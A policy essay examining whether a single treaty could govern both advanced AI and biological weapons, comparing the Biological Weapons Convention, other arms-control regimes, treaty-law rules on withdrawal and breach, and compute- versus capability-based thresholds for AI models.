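# Whether one international treaty can govern both advanced AI and biological weapons

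## Biological weapons, advanced AI and the law that exists for each

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin (a poison made by a living organism) held for hostile use, together with the means to deliver it. Anthrax bacteria, the smallpox virus and botulinum toxin are the usual examples. A bomb, missile, crop sprayer or envelope can deliver such an agent.

Diplomats have grouped biological weapons with nuclear and chemical ones since 1948, when a United Nations commission put all three into a single definition of "weapons of mass destruction". One attack with any of them can kill a great many people, most of them probably civilians. Some biological agents also multiply and pass from person to person, so the harm may not be proportional to the amount released. This is also a drawback for an army, because the disease can spread back to its own side. James Lewis, a technology-policy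 specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use. He overstates how easy they are to create. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier spent years on anthrax and botulinum toxin without causing any known casualties.

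Most of what goes into a biological weapon has ordinary uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A paper on how a virus enters human cells helps drug designers, but it might also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Equipment, knowledge or software that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends is called dual-use.

Advanced AI is unusually dual-use. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the computing facilities that train and run them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts step by step using enormous quantities of text, code and images until the model gives useful answers. Training takes data centres full of specialised chips, but the finished parameters are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. "General-purpose" means that the same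 model can do many jobs, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering questions about virology. Since September 2026 the US government has called the technology "super intelligence" (SI). President Trump prefers the new term because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

States treat these models as a security matter partly because a rival's lead in the technology could become a military lead. A model that finds errors in software can find them in an adversary's software. States also worry about people whom no state controls. The British government raised this worry in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* of the chemical weapons treaty in November 2026, saying that AI offers opportunities for peaceful chemistry and for verification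 but could also change the threat and make it more common. The same month, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, listed AI-enabled risks, along with threats to agriculture and to materiel, among the things a stronger ban on biological weapons must cover.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

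The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, while the BWC also banned possessing them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators secured this ban by leaving chemical weapons for a later treaty. The BWC has only fifteen articles, and about half of them matter for AI.

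Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, in the wording that UNODA reproduces. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article doesn't list forbidden organisms. Legality depends on what the agent is for and how much of it there is, a test that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of anthrax spores, but a government that holds several hundred kilograms of the same spores, with no medical programme to match, has broken the treaty.

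The criterion has kept the treaty up to date. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. CEPA reports that US researchers have used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Article I, as written, would forbid using the same method to make a virus for killing people.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not cover a general-purpose AI model, even if someone uses it to design a biological agent. The model is not an agent, a toxin or a means of delivery, and it could count as "equipment" only if its makers had designed it for the hostile use of such agents. A state that uses the model in a weapons programme breaks the treaty by having the programme, but Article I does not address a company's sale of the same model to the public.

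Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention using the weapons, but in 1996 the parties declared at a review conference that the ban extends to use. Such declarations, which UNODA calls additional understandings, have been the normal way to develop the convention. They don't need ratification, but in practice every state at the conference has to agree.

Article III forbids a party to transfer the banned items to any recipient, or to help others get them. In UNODA's summary, the ban on assistance covers "anyone", but the treaty itself names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Later review conferences read the article as also covering recipients below the level of the state. The difference could matter for AI, where the fear is that a commercial product will help a small group or one person.

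Treaties bind states rather than people or companies, so Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the development and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In practice, these measures are criminal law, laboratory licensing and export controls, which vary a great deal between countries. If the BWC affects an AI developer today, it does so through the laws that the developer's own government chooses to pass under this article.

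A party that suspects another of cheating can invoke Article V, which obliges the parties to consult and cooperate over any problem, or Article VI, which lets it ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Five Council members hold a veto, including Britain, Russia and the United States, which are also the BWC's depositaries, the governments that receive other states' ratifications. Russia brought the first Article VI complaint in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money, and its proposal for an investigation won two of the Council's fifteen votes.

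Article X, by contrast, commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it. A fermenter that one government regards as aid under Article X may look to another like a transfer banned by Article III, and the only test in the text for deciding between them is the general-purpose criterion.

The remaining three articles govern how the treaty changes and ends. Under Article XI, any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties (currently 95 states) have accepted it, and only for those that have. An amendment about AI could in principle enter into force without the United States or China, which would leave the parties bound by two different versions of the convention.

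Article XII provides for review conferences that must consider "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to this Convention" (English text in the East German law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1972), so AI already belongs on their agenda. The convention's introductory booklet, *Biological Weapons Convention*, reports nine such conferences since 1980 and puts the tenth in 2027.

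Article XIII gives the BWC unlimited duration. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were.

By UNODA's count, 189 states are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, and four more have signed but not ratified it. Including those four, eight states are not parties. According to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the eight include Israel, and the four signatories include Syria and Somalia.

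A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva serves these 189 states. It had three permanent posts until the 2022 review conference agreed to add a fourth. The unit organises meetings, keeps the record of additional understandings and collects reports known as confidence-building measures. In these reports, parties describe such things as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but do not prove that they comply with the treaty. The unit has no power to inspect. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections collapsed in 2001, and *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) found that there was still no independent inspection body in November 2026. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositaries, ran a very large secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years after the treaty took effect, and no other party had the right to inspect it.

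### Two treaties with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, uses the same general-purpose criterion but adds lists of chemicals, a duty to declare them and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has a staff of several hundred. Its inspectors watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. They also visit chemical plants to check what states have declared, and a party may demand an inspection of another party at short notice. In its November statement Britain credited the convention with helping to rid the world of entire declared stockpiles, but accused Russia of breaking it by using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot-control agents in Ukraine. Inspectors evidently do not guarantee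 compliance, but a state that alleges a breach can take its case to the OPCW. Britain asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and the BWC has no body that could receive such a request. Toxins fall under both conventions, and the OPCW may soon do more about them. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's Foreign Office backed a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories to analyse them.

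The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate on disarmament. The others renounce nuclear weapons and are assured access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium against each state's own accounts, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This method depends on bomb material being scarce, coming from a few large plants and staying where someone puts it. A single vial of bacteria, by contrast, can be grown into a large stock in days. Advanced AI shares features with both, since the best chips are scarce and countable but copies of a finished model are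 neither.

### What binds states on AI

As of November 2026, no global treaty governs how states or companies train, hold or use advanced AI models. The closest is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. It applies to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The European Union has declared that it will use its own AI Act. The convention does not limit the capabilities of AI models.

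Article 3 also excludes most of what an arms-control treaty would cover. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all and, with some exceptions, does not cover research on systems that have not yet been made available for use. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the obligations are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone can enforce them. The criticism is fair if the convention is judged as arms control, but the drafters were writing a human-rights treaty.

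The convention is also not in force, although some websites report that it is. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, by the count of the Council of Europe (2026), and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed 21 signatures and one ratification, made by the European Union on 15 May. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so none of the three required member-state ratifications has been made. The United States signed in 2024, but China and Russia have not signed. A state outside the Council that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party must consent.

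Other talks have produced less. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether it would be binding, since the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and the forum works by consensus, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Such an accord would cover battlefield weapons, not general-purpose models in data centres. The United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither limits what the two countries may build. The firmest international rule against a biological weapon made with AI is therefore still Article I of the BWC.

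The main reason to cover both subjects in one agreement is that AI may put biological weapons within reach of more people. If so, a weapons ban that ignores AI models would leave part of the danger unaddressed, as would an AI deal that ignores laboratories. Another reason is diplomatic, since governments that refuse to discuss limits on AI in general might discuss this one hazard, which all of them have cause to fear. On the day of the September summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, urged Presidents Trump and Xi in *Trump-Xi Summit* to start work on AI and bioweapons, though it made the urgency conditional on the AI companies' reports being correct. Lewis, writing for CEPA a month earlier, had rejected the idea. "AI is not a weapon," he argues, and where it makes existing weapons worse the remedy is to amend the agreements that already cover them. He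 also doubts that Washington, Beijing and Moscow want such a deal, and objects that it would be hard to verify. The two sides differ over how much AI adds to the biological danger, and over whether states that could not agree on inspectors for a weapon they had all renounced would accept them for an industry they are competing to lead.

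## What "a single treaty" could mean

Lewis's alternative to a joint deal is to amend the existing agreements, which would itself put AI into the BWC. So part of the dispute over "one treaty" is about which document people mean. At least five arrangements could be called that. They differ in what a state has to accept, and even more in what happens when it stops complying.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the standard rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whether embodied in a single instrument or in two or more related instruments". Two documents with different titles can therefore legally be one treaty if the states that wrote them intended them as one agreement.

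### Five forms

A common text is a single document whose rules cover both advanced AI and biological weapons. For example, each party might declare its high-security laboratories and its largest data centres to one international body, and admit the same inspectors to both. A state that wanted to accept the rules on only one subject could not join unless the text allowed partial membership.

A framework treaty sets general rules, such as definitions and procedures for settling disputes, and leaves the substance to protocols that states ratify separately. Here, one protocol would cover biological weapons and another would cover AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has this structure, but it requires each state that joins to accept at least two of its protocols, which shows that negotiators can limit how freely states choose among them.

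A package deal is a set of separate agreements that states negotiate together and accept or reject as a whole, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the SALT agreements of 1972. Negotiators can link the agreements by stating in each that it takes effect only when the other does. Once both are in force, that clause has no further effect, and states can normally amend or withdraw from each agreement separately.

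States could also extend an existing treaty to AI. The BWC's parties could do this by amending it, by agreeing at a review conference on how to interpret its existing articles, or by adding a protocol. The protocol option resembles a framework treaty, except that the ban on biological weapons would stay in the main text, which every party must accept, and only the AI rules would be optional.

Lastly, two treaties could remain separate but share a secretariat or inspectors. IAEA inspectors already work under both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and regional treaties, such as the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. AI has no such agency to share. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General noted a call for states to explore creating one, with the power to set standards and "enable verification", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents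 Advance*.

| Form | Who must consent | What a state can decline | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | Each state that joins, to all of it | Nothing, unless the text allows reservations or partial membership | One amendment procedure for both subjects |
| Framework treaty with two protocols | Each state, to the framework and to each protocol | Either protocol, unless the framework makes both compulsory | Each protocol separately |
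| Package deal | Each state, to both texts | Nothing at the start | Each text separately |
| BWC with an AI amendment | A majority of the parties, before it takes effect for those that accept it | The amendment | A further amendment |
| BWC with an agreed interpretation | In practice, every state at the conference | Nothing for itself alone, but it can block the text for everyone | A later conference |
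| BWC with an added AI protocol | Each state that ratifies the protocol | The protocol | The protocol's own procedure |
| Two treaties with shared inspectors | The parties to each treaty, who must also agree to share | Either treaty | Each treaty separately; the sharing arrangement by agreement of both |

A new common treaty would not automatically replace the BWC. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a later treaty on the same subject automatically ends an earlier one only if all parties to the earlier treaty join the later one, and either intend it to govern the subject or cannot apply the two together. Some of the BWC's 189 parties would very probably stay out, at least for years. In the meantime, under Article 30, two states that belonged to both treaties would follow the newer one wherever the two conflicted, while a state in both and a state in the BWC alone would still owe each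 other what the BWC requires.

All of these forms differ from issue linkage, a bargaining tactic that makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. For example, a government might refuse to discuss laboratory inspections until a rival eased its controls on AI chips. Those talks could then produce a single treaty, two legally separate treaties, or no agreement. After signature, the text of any treaty determines whether the two subjects stay linked.

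### Extending a treaty without rewriting it

Of the three ways to extend the BWC, an agreed interpretation requires the least of governments because it needs no ratification. Its legal basis is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, under which anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about what it means. However, an interpretation must stay within the treaty's wording. The parties could plausibly agree that the ban on assistance in Article III covers giving a weapons programme an AI model trained to design toxins, but they could not interpret the 1972 text as creating an inspectorate or a compute threshold (a limit defined by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

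BWC delegates are slow to agree even on modest wording. Since 2022 the BWC has had a working group on strengthening the convention, with science and technology among its seven topics (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). When the group's ninth session opened in August, delegates had trouble turning informally agreed wording into formally agreed text (CBW Events, *WG9*, 2026). They ended the week by adopting a brief procedural report, with one session left and the substantive draft still under revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

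The OPCW has made more progress on AI, without amending its treaty. Its Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI for 2025. The fifteen members came from universities, companies and armed forces, and represented fourteen of the treaty's parties, including China and the United States. They met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, with funding from the European Union and the United States.

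In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group concluded that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Software that plans how to make a molecule can reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical. The group was also concerned about cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A customer who uses both the software and a cloud laboratory might obtain a complex molecule without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment, so authorities that watch purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity.

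The group's remedies are mild by comparison. Half of its sixteen recommendations concern tools and staff for the OPCW, such as software to process states' declarations, a secure chatbot and people who know how to build AI systems. Under others, the OPCW would keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, talk to them about misuse, and draw up warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries. No recommendation would amend the convention or place a legal duty on an AI developer. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

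On 10 March 2026 the Director-General told member states that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt the report and that he then had to endorse it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At the same session India (2026) took note of the recommendations and asked the parties to consult on them, including on their cost.

So the OPCW now pays attention to AI but has not extended its law to cover it. The ban probably already covered AI-designed poisons. In the same statement, the Director-General repeated that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. But the convention does not regulate the model that designed the poison, and a year of expert work did not produce a proposal for doing so.

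Even this much would be hard to copy under the BWC, which has no scientific advisory board to give a working group its task. IAP, a global network of science academies, held a trial run of such a board in Trieste in February 2024, with AI as the subject. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, stressed the need for continuous review of AI trends, which a two-day trial cannot provide.

### When a party leaves or breaks the AI rules

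Suppose a country has accepted both a ban on biological weapons and a limit on training AI models. It then gives notice that it is withdrawing from the AI limit, or other parties catch it training a model far above the limit. Does the ban on biological weapons still bind it?

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. If a combined treaty had no special exit clause, a country that wanted to leave the AI half would have to leave the biological half too. The older BWC would still bind it, provided that it was a party and had not left that treaty too. Article 43 adds that withdrawal does not release a state from duties it has independently of the treaty, so the 1925 Geneva Protocol and customary law would still forbid it to use biological weapons. The country would escape only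 the duties the new treaty had added, which might well include inspections of its laboratories.

An amended BWC is more dangerous in this respect. Unless the amendment had its own withdrawal clause, a party that had accepted it could escape the AI limit only by leaving the whole convention. No other treaty would then ban that country from possessing biological weapons in general, though the Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover toxins. A party could not withdraw separately from an agreed interpretation, so if it came to dislike the interpretation, it could dispute the reading or leave the convention.

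Withdrawal does much less damage where the AI rules are in a separate text. A country could leave an AI protocol and remain in the biological one, if the framework treaty allowed that, and it could leave an AI protocol to the BWC and still be bound by Article I. Two treaties with shared inspectors are safer still in principle, but a government that had expelled the inspectors from its data centres might also refuse to admit their colleagues to its vaccine plants. The effect of withdrawing from a package deal is harder to predict. If its two texts are separate treaties, the country may leave one of them, but if the negotiators meant them as related instruments of one treaty, Article 44 would apply to both together.

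A breach works differently, because in all five forms the ban would still bind the state that broke it unless other parties suspended or ended it. Article 60 lets them respond to a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the other parties agree unanimously, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part, either with the offender or among everyone. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

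When a treaty is of a kind where a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may also suspend it with respect to itself, in whole or in part. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, since each state disarms on the understanding that the others will. Under a single treaty on AI and biological weapons, if one country trained an oversized model, another could claim the right to suspend all its own obligations, including its promise not to make biological weapons.

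Other parties could reasonably reply that an oversized training run does not change anyone's position on anthrax, so the second country should suspend only the AI rules. They could also cite the exception in Article 60 for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, although it is arguable whether a weapons ban counts as one. They would also have a precedent, since no other party suspended the BWC when Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Governments probably would not rush to rearm, but there is a risk that one already wanting to would have a legal excuse.

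If the AI rules were in a separate treaty or protocol, a breach of them would not normally entitle the other parties to suspend the biological weapons ban under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Toxins such as ricin are already covered by two separate treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. If a state left the first, the second would still bar it from making ricin for hostile use.

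The Vienna Convention also sets conditions for ending only part of a treaty on certain other grounds, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. The ground must concern only particular clauses, and those clauses must be able to operate separately. They must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the whole treaty, and continuing with the rest must not be unjust. A treaty reached through hard bargaining could fail the consent condition. If one power accepted laboratory inspections only because it got AI limits in return, those limits were an essential basis of its consent, so another party could not use such a ground to end the limits alone.

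These are default rules, and negotiators may write others. The convention does not formally govern the BWC, because it applies only to treaties that states concluded after it took effect for them, which was in 1980 for the earliest parties. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the convention's rules on breach largely restate customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the convention.

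An arrangement can reasonably be called a single treaty if a state that accepts both sets of rules cannot later drop the AI rules and stay in the biological weapons ban. A common text or an AI amendment to the BWC would normally meet this test. An agreed interpretation of the BWC also meets it, though it would govern AI only where someone used it for biological weapons. A package deal or a framework treaty meets the test only if its drafters permanently tie the two parts together. An AI protocol that BWC parties can refuse is a second treaty, and so is an AI treaty that merely shares inspectors with a biological one.

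Whether one treaty can govern both subjects therefore depends on what "a single treaty" means. If it means two treaties that share inspectors, states must want each treaty for its own sake. With a common text, they must accept that a dispute over data centres could make them lose the rules on biological weapons as well.

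## A banned weapon and a general-purpose technology

Any agreement would need rules for two things that have little in common except that both are dual-use. The BWC bans all biological weapons, so its parties argue only about whether a particular stock or laboratory falls under the ban. Advanced AI is lawful almost everywhere, and people use it daily for ordinary work, so a treaty could not ban it outright without closing a large industry. Negotiators would have to decide which models or uses to forbid, and they have no agreed list to start from.

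### Holders, traces and copies

No government admits to having biological weapons. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *How Biological Weapons Work*, most countries with pharmaceutical and medical industries have the technical capacity to make them. Some analysts think a newcomer would struggle without hands-on experience of the agents. Small laboratories also matter, because a non-state group might try to make the weapons.

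Far fewer actors hold advanced AI. Epoch AI, which researches the AI industry, reported in April 2026 that Google controls more AI computing power than anyone else. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the best ones. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. On this evidence, a handful of governments could regulate the training of the most capable models, whereas a ban on biological weapons needs nearly every state to take part.

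The physical traces of making a biological weapon and training an AI model differ just as much. A weapons programme can grow bacteria in a modest building with equipment that breweries also use, and Lewis recalls in his CEPA article that earlier arms controllers considered restricting breweries. Training a frontier AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, by Barnett's figures, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But running the finished model takes only a few chips, so if a treaty came into force after someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to search for it much as they would for a hidden fermenter.

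Bacteria and AI models can both be multiplied from a single sample, but models are easier to copy. Bacteria need nutrients, the right temperature and skilled handling, and a culture can die. A model needs suitable chips to run, but its owner can send an exact copy abroad in hours. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models (those whose developers publish the parameters) at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

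It is hard to prove that a state has destroyed all of its biological weapons or all copies of an AI model. A state could burn its anthrax in front of inspectors and keep one vial, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to show rivals that every copy of a model is gone. A hidden model would be easier to use than a hidden vial, because it needs only chips to run, while the bacteria would still have to be grown, processed and delivered.

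Techniques for altering organisms have changed enormously since 1972, but the general-purpose criterion still covers them. AI developers replace their best models within months and keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a treaty that set a fixed technical limit would start to go out of date as soon as it was signed.

### What each is worth to an army

Many strategists think biological weapons are a poor choice for a state. *State Actors and Germ Warfare*, from the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, calls their effects "delayed, unpredictable, and difficult to control". Smallpox usually takes more than a week to cause symptoms, so it cannot stop an attack already under way. Wind, sunlight and the victims' immunity affect how many people fall ill, which makes the result hard to plan around. Lewis also claims these weapons are as likely to infect the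 attacker as the enemy, but that is hard to believe of anthrax, which almost never passes from person to person.

AI has few of these drawbacks. The same model can help a government with intelligence analysis, logistics and software in both peace and war, its owner can switch it off, and it earns money. Barnett argues that a state which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that economic and military pressure may push even a cautious government to keep going. He asserts the military part more than he demonstrates it, but governments behave as if it were true. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required him to, but no leading AI power has made a comparable offer about its best models.

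States have still run biological weapons programmes. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. *The Germy Paradox*, a series of blog essays on biological weapons, recounts that the Soviet Union's secret programme was the largest in history and that Iraq hid another very large one until 1991. Carl Ford, a former US Assistant Secretary of State for Intelligence and Research, argued in remarks reproduced by A.T. Still University that biological weapons are cheap, easy to disguise within commercial ventures and potentially as devastating as nuclear ones, so they attract states that want to deter a stronger opponent. Gregory Koblentz's *Living Weapons* makes a similar argument, which appears on Rorotoko, a site where authors present their books.

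This fits Iraq well, but it doesn't fit the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The supposed drawbacks may depend on the attacker's plan. Delay is a serious fault in a battlefield weapon, but it suits an attacker who wants to be gone before anyone falls ill and hopes doctors will think the outbreak is natural. Cross (2021), in *Biological Weapons in the ‘Shadow War’*, reports the view of Joseph Buccina, Dylan George and Andy Weber that China and Russia could use biological agents in a "low-boil" way, to undermine the United States without open war. This is conjecture, unlike the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, which did exist.

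States give up little by accepting a ban on biological weapons, because the weapons have low military value, but that does not guarantee they will keep the ban. States with money can also get around controls on materials and knowledge fairly easily, which is why NTI is now looking at how to make such weapons less attractive. States probably have a much stronger incentive to stay outside an AI treaty or cheat on it.

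### Purpose, compute or capability

Negotiators could use three kinds of rule to define what an AI treaty forbids. A purpose rule forbids an activity because of what it is for, as Article I of the BWC does. A compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A capability rule covers every model that scores above a set level on tests, such as tests of solving problems in a virology laboratory.

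Existing laws rely mostly on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a much stricter limit. States would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would also ban human-level AI whatever its training compute. This second ban is based on capability, but the draft contains no test for it and defines human-level AI only as reaching human performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks".

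Compute is a popular proxy for risk because regulators can measure it fairly easily and developers can estimate it before training starts. However, it is a very imperfect one, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues, because it is further removed from harm than capability is, and capability is already an imperfect proxy.

ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This helps researchers design treatments, but it might also help someone alter a toxin. A purpose rule would let the company build and publish ESM3 and would forbid only its use by a weapons programme.

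The European threshold does not cover ESM3 either. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), training it took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the 10²⁵ threshold. Another criterion in the Commission's guidelines is the ability to generate language, and ESM3 does not work in human language. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could still designate ESM3 by decision. An annex to the Act lists biological sequences among the relevant types of input and output, but the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is "general-purpose". Miotti's draft would make ESM3 illegal because its training compute is 7% over the draft's limit.

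Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download. That cannot be right. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of units of training data. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units, this gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. A compute threshold is therefore most likely to miss the version that is easiest to misuse.

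A capability rule could cover ESM3 at any size, but testers would struggle to apply it. Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, stresses that biological designs need repeated testing in the physical world. To test conclusively whether a model can design a dangerous toxin, a state would have to make the toxin, and it would need a peaceful justification under Article I to do so. Testers would probably have to settle for computer predictions or harmless substitutes.

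Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, describes a distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. A developer could therefore distill a model above a training-compute threshold into a nearly equivalent one far below it.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model (trained on its answers), but the amended version dropped that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) along with the compute used for the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison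 Chart* (2025). This covers a developer who trains one model in stages, but does not clearly cover one who distills a large model into a new small one.

A rule based on purpose would not help with distilled models, since most people who distil a model just want something cheaper to run. A rule based on capability would cover a small model as readily as a large one, provided that somebody tested it. But many developers adapt existing models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A duty to test every result would therefore apply to students and hobbyists as well as companies. New York's abandoned clause was more practical because it extended the large model's status to models distilled from it.

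The user decides what a general AI assistant is used for, and that purpose may change with the next question. A compute threshold would cover the assistant, including all its harmless uses, if its training used enough compute.

Tests can measure the assistant's skill in biology separately from its other skills, so a capability rule looks best suited to this case. But the score depends on how the testers run the model. Letting it work longer on each problem, or giving it search tools, can improve the answers without further training. An assistant might therefore pass its test one year and exceed the limit the next with the same parameters. Compute thresholds do not solve this either, because *Beyond Training* finds that every existing regime counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model afterwards.

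A sensible rule would combine compute thresholds with model testing. *Beyond Training* treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen. Regulators would use training compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. This should work reasonably well for large assistants. It would still miss small biological models unless the treaty named them as a separate category, and distilled models unless the treaty required tracing their origin.

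### How fast a threshold decays

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability each year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that took *C* FLOP to train will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. If *g* is 6, it will take 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A treaty that kept its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would by then allow anyone to train a model as capable as those it was meant to restrict.

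Nobody knows *g* precisely. The low estimates come from small experiments. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used records from a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible, and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year with the training data held fixed. Better data would raise this to about 2.2.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale and estimates how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but the two oldest families imply factors of 5 and 4, and the newest implies 20. The paper excludes distilled models, so it may overstate how much compute a latecomer needs once there is a larger model to learn from. In a February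 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho guessed a factor of 10 a year, but said his guess could easily change. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300.

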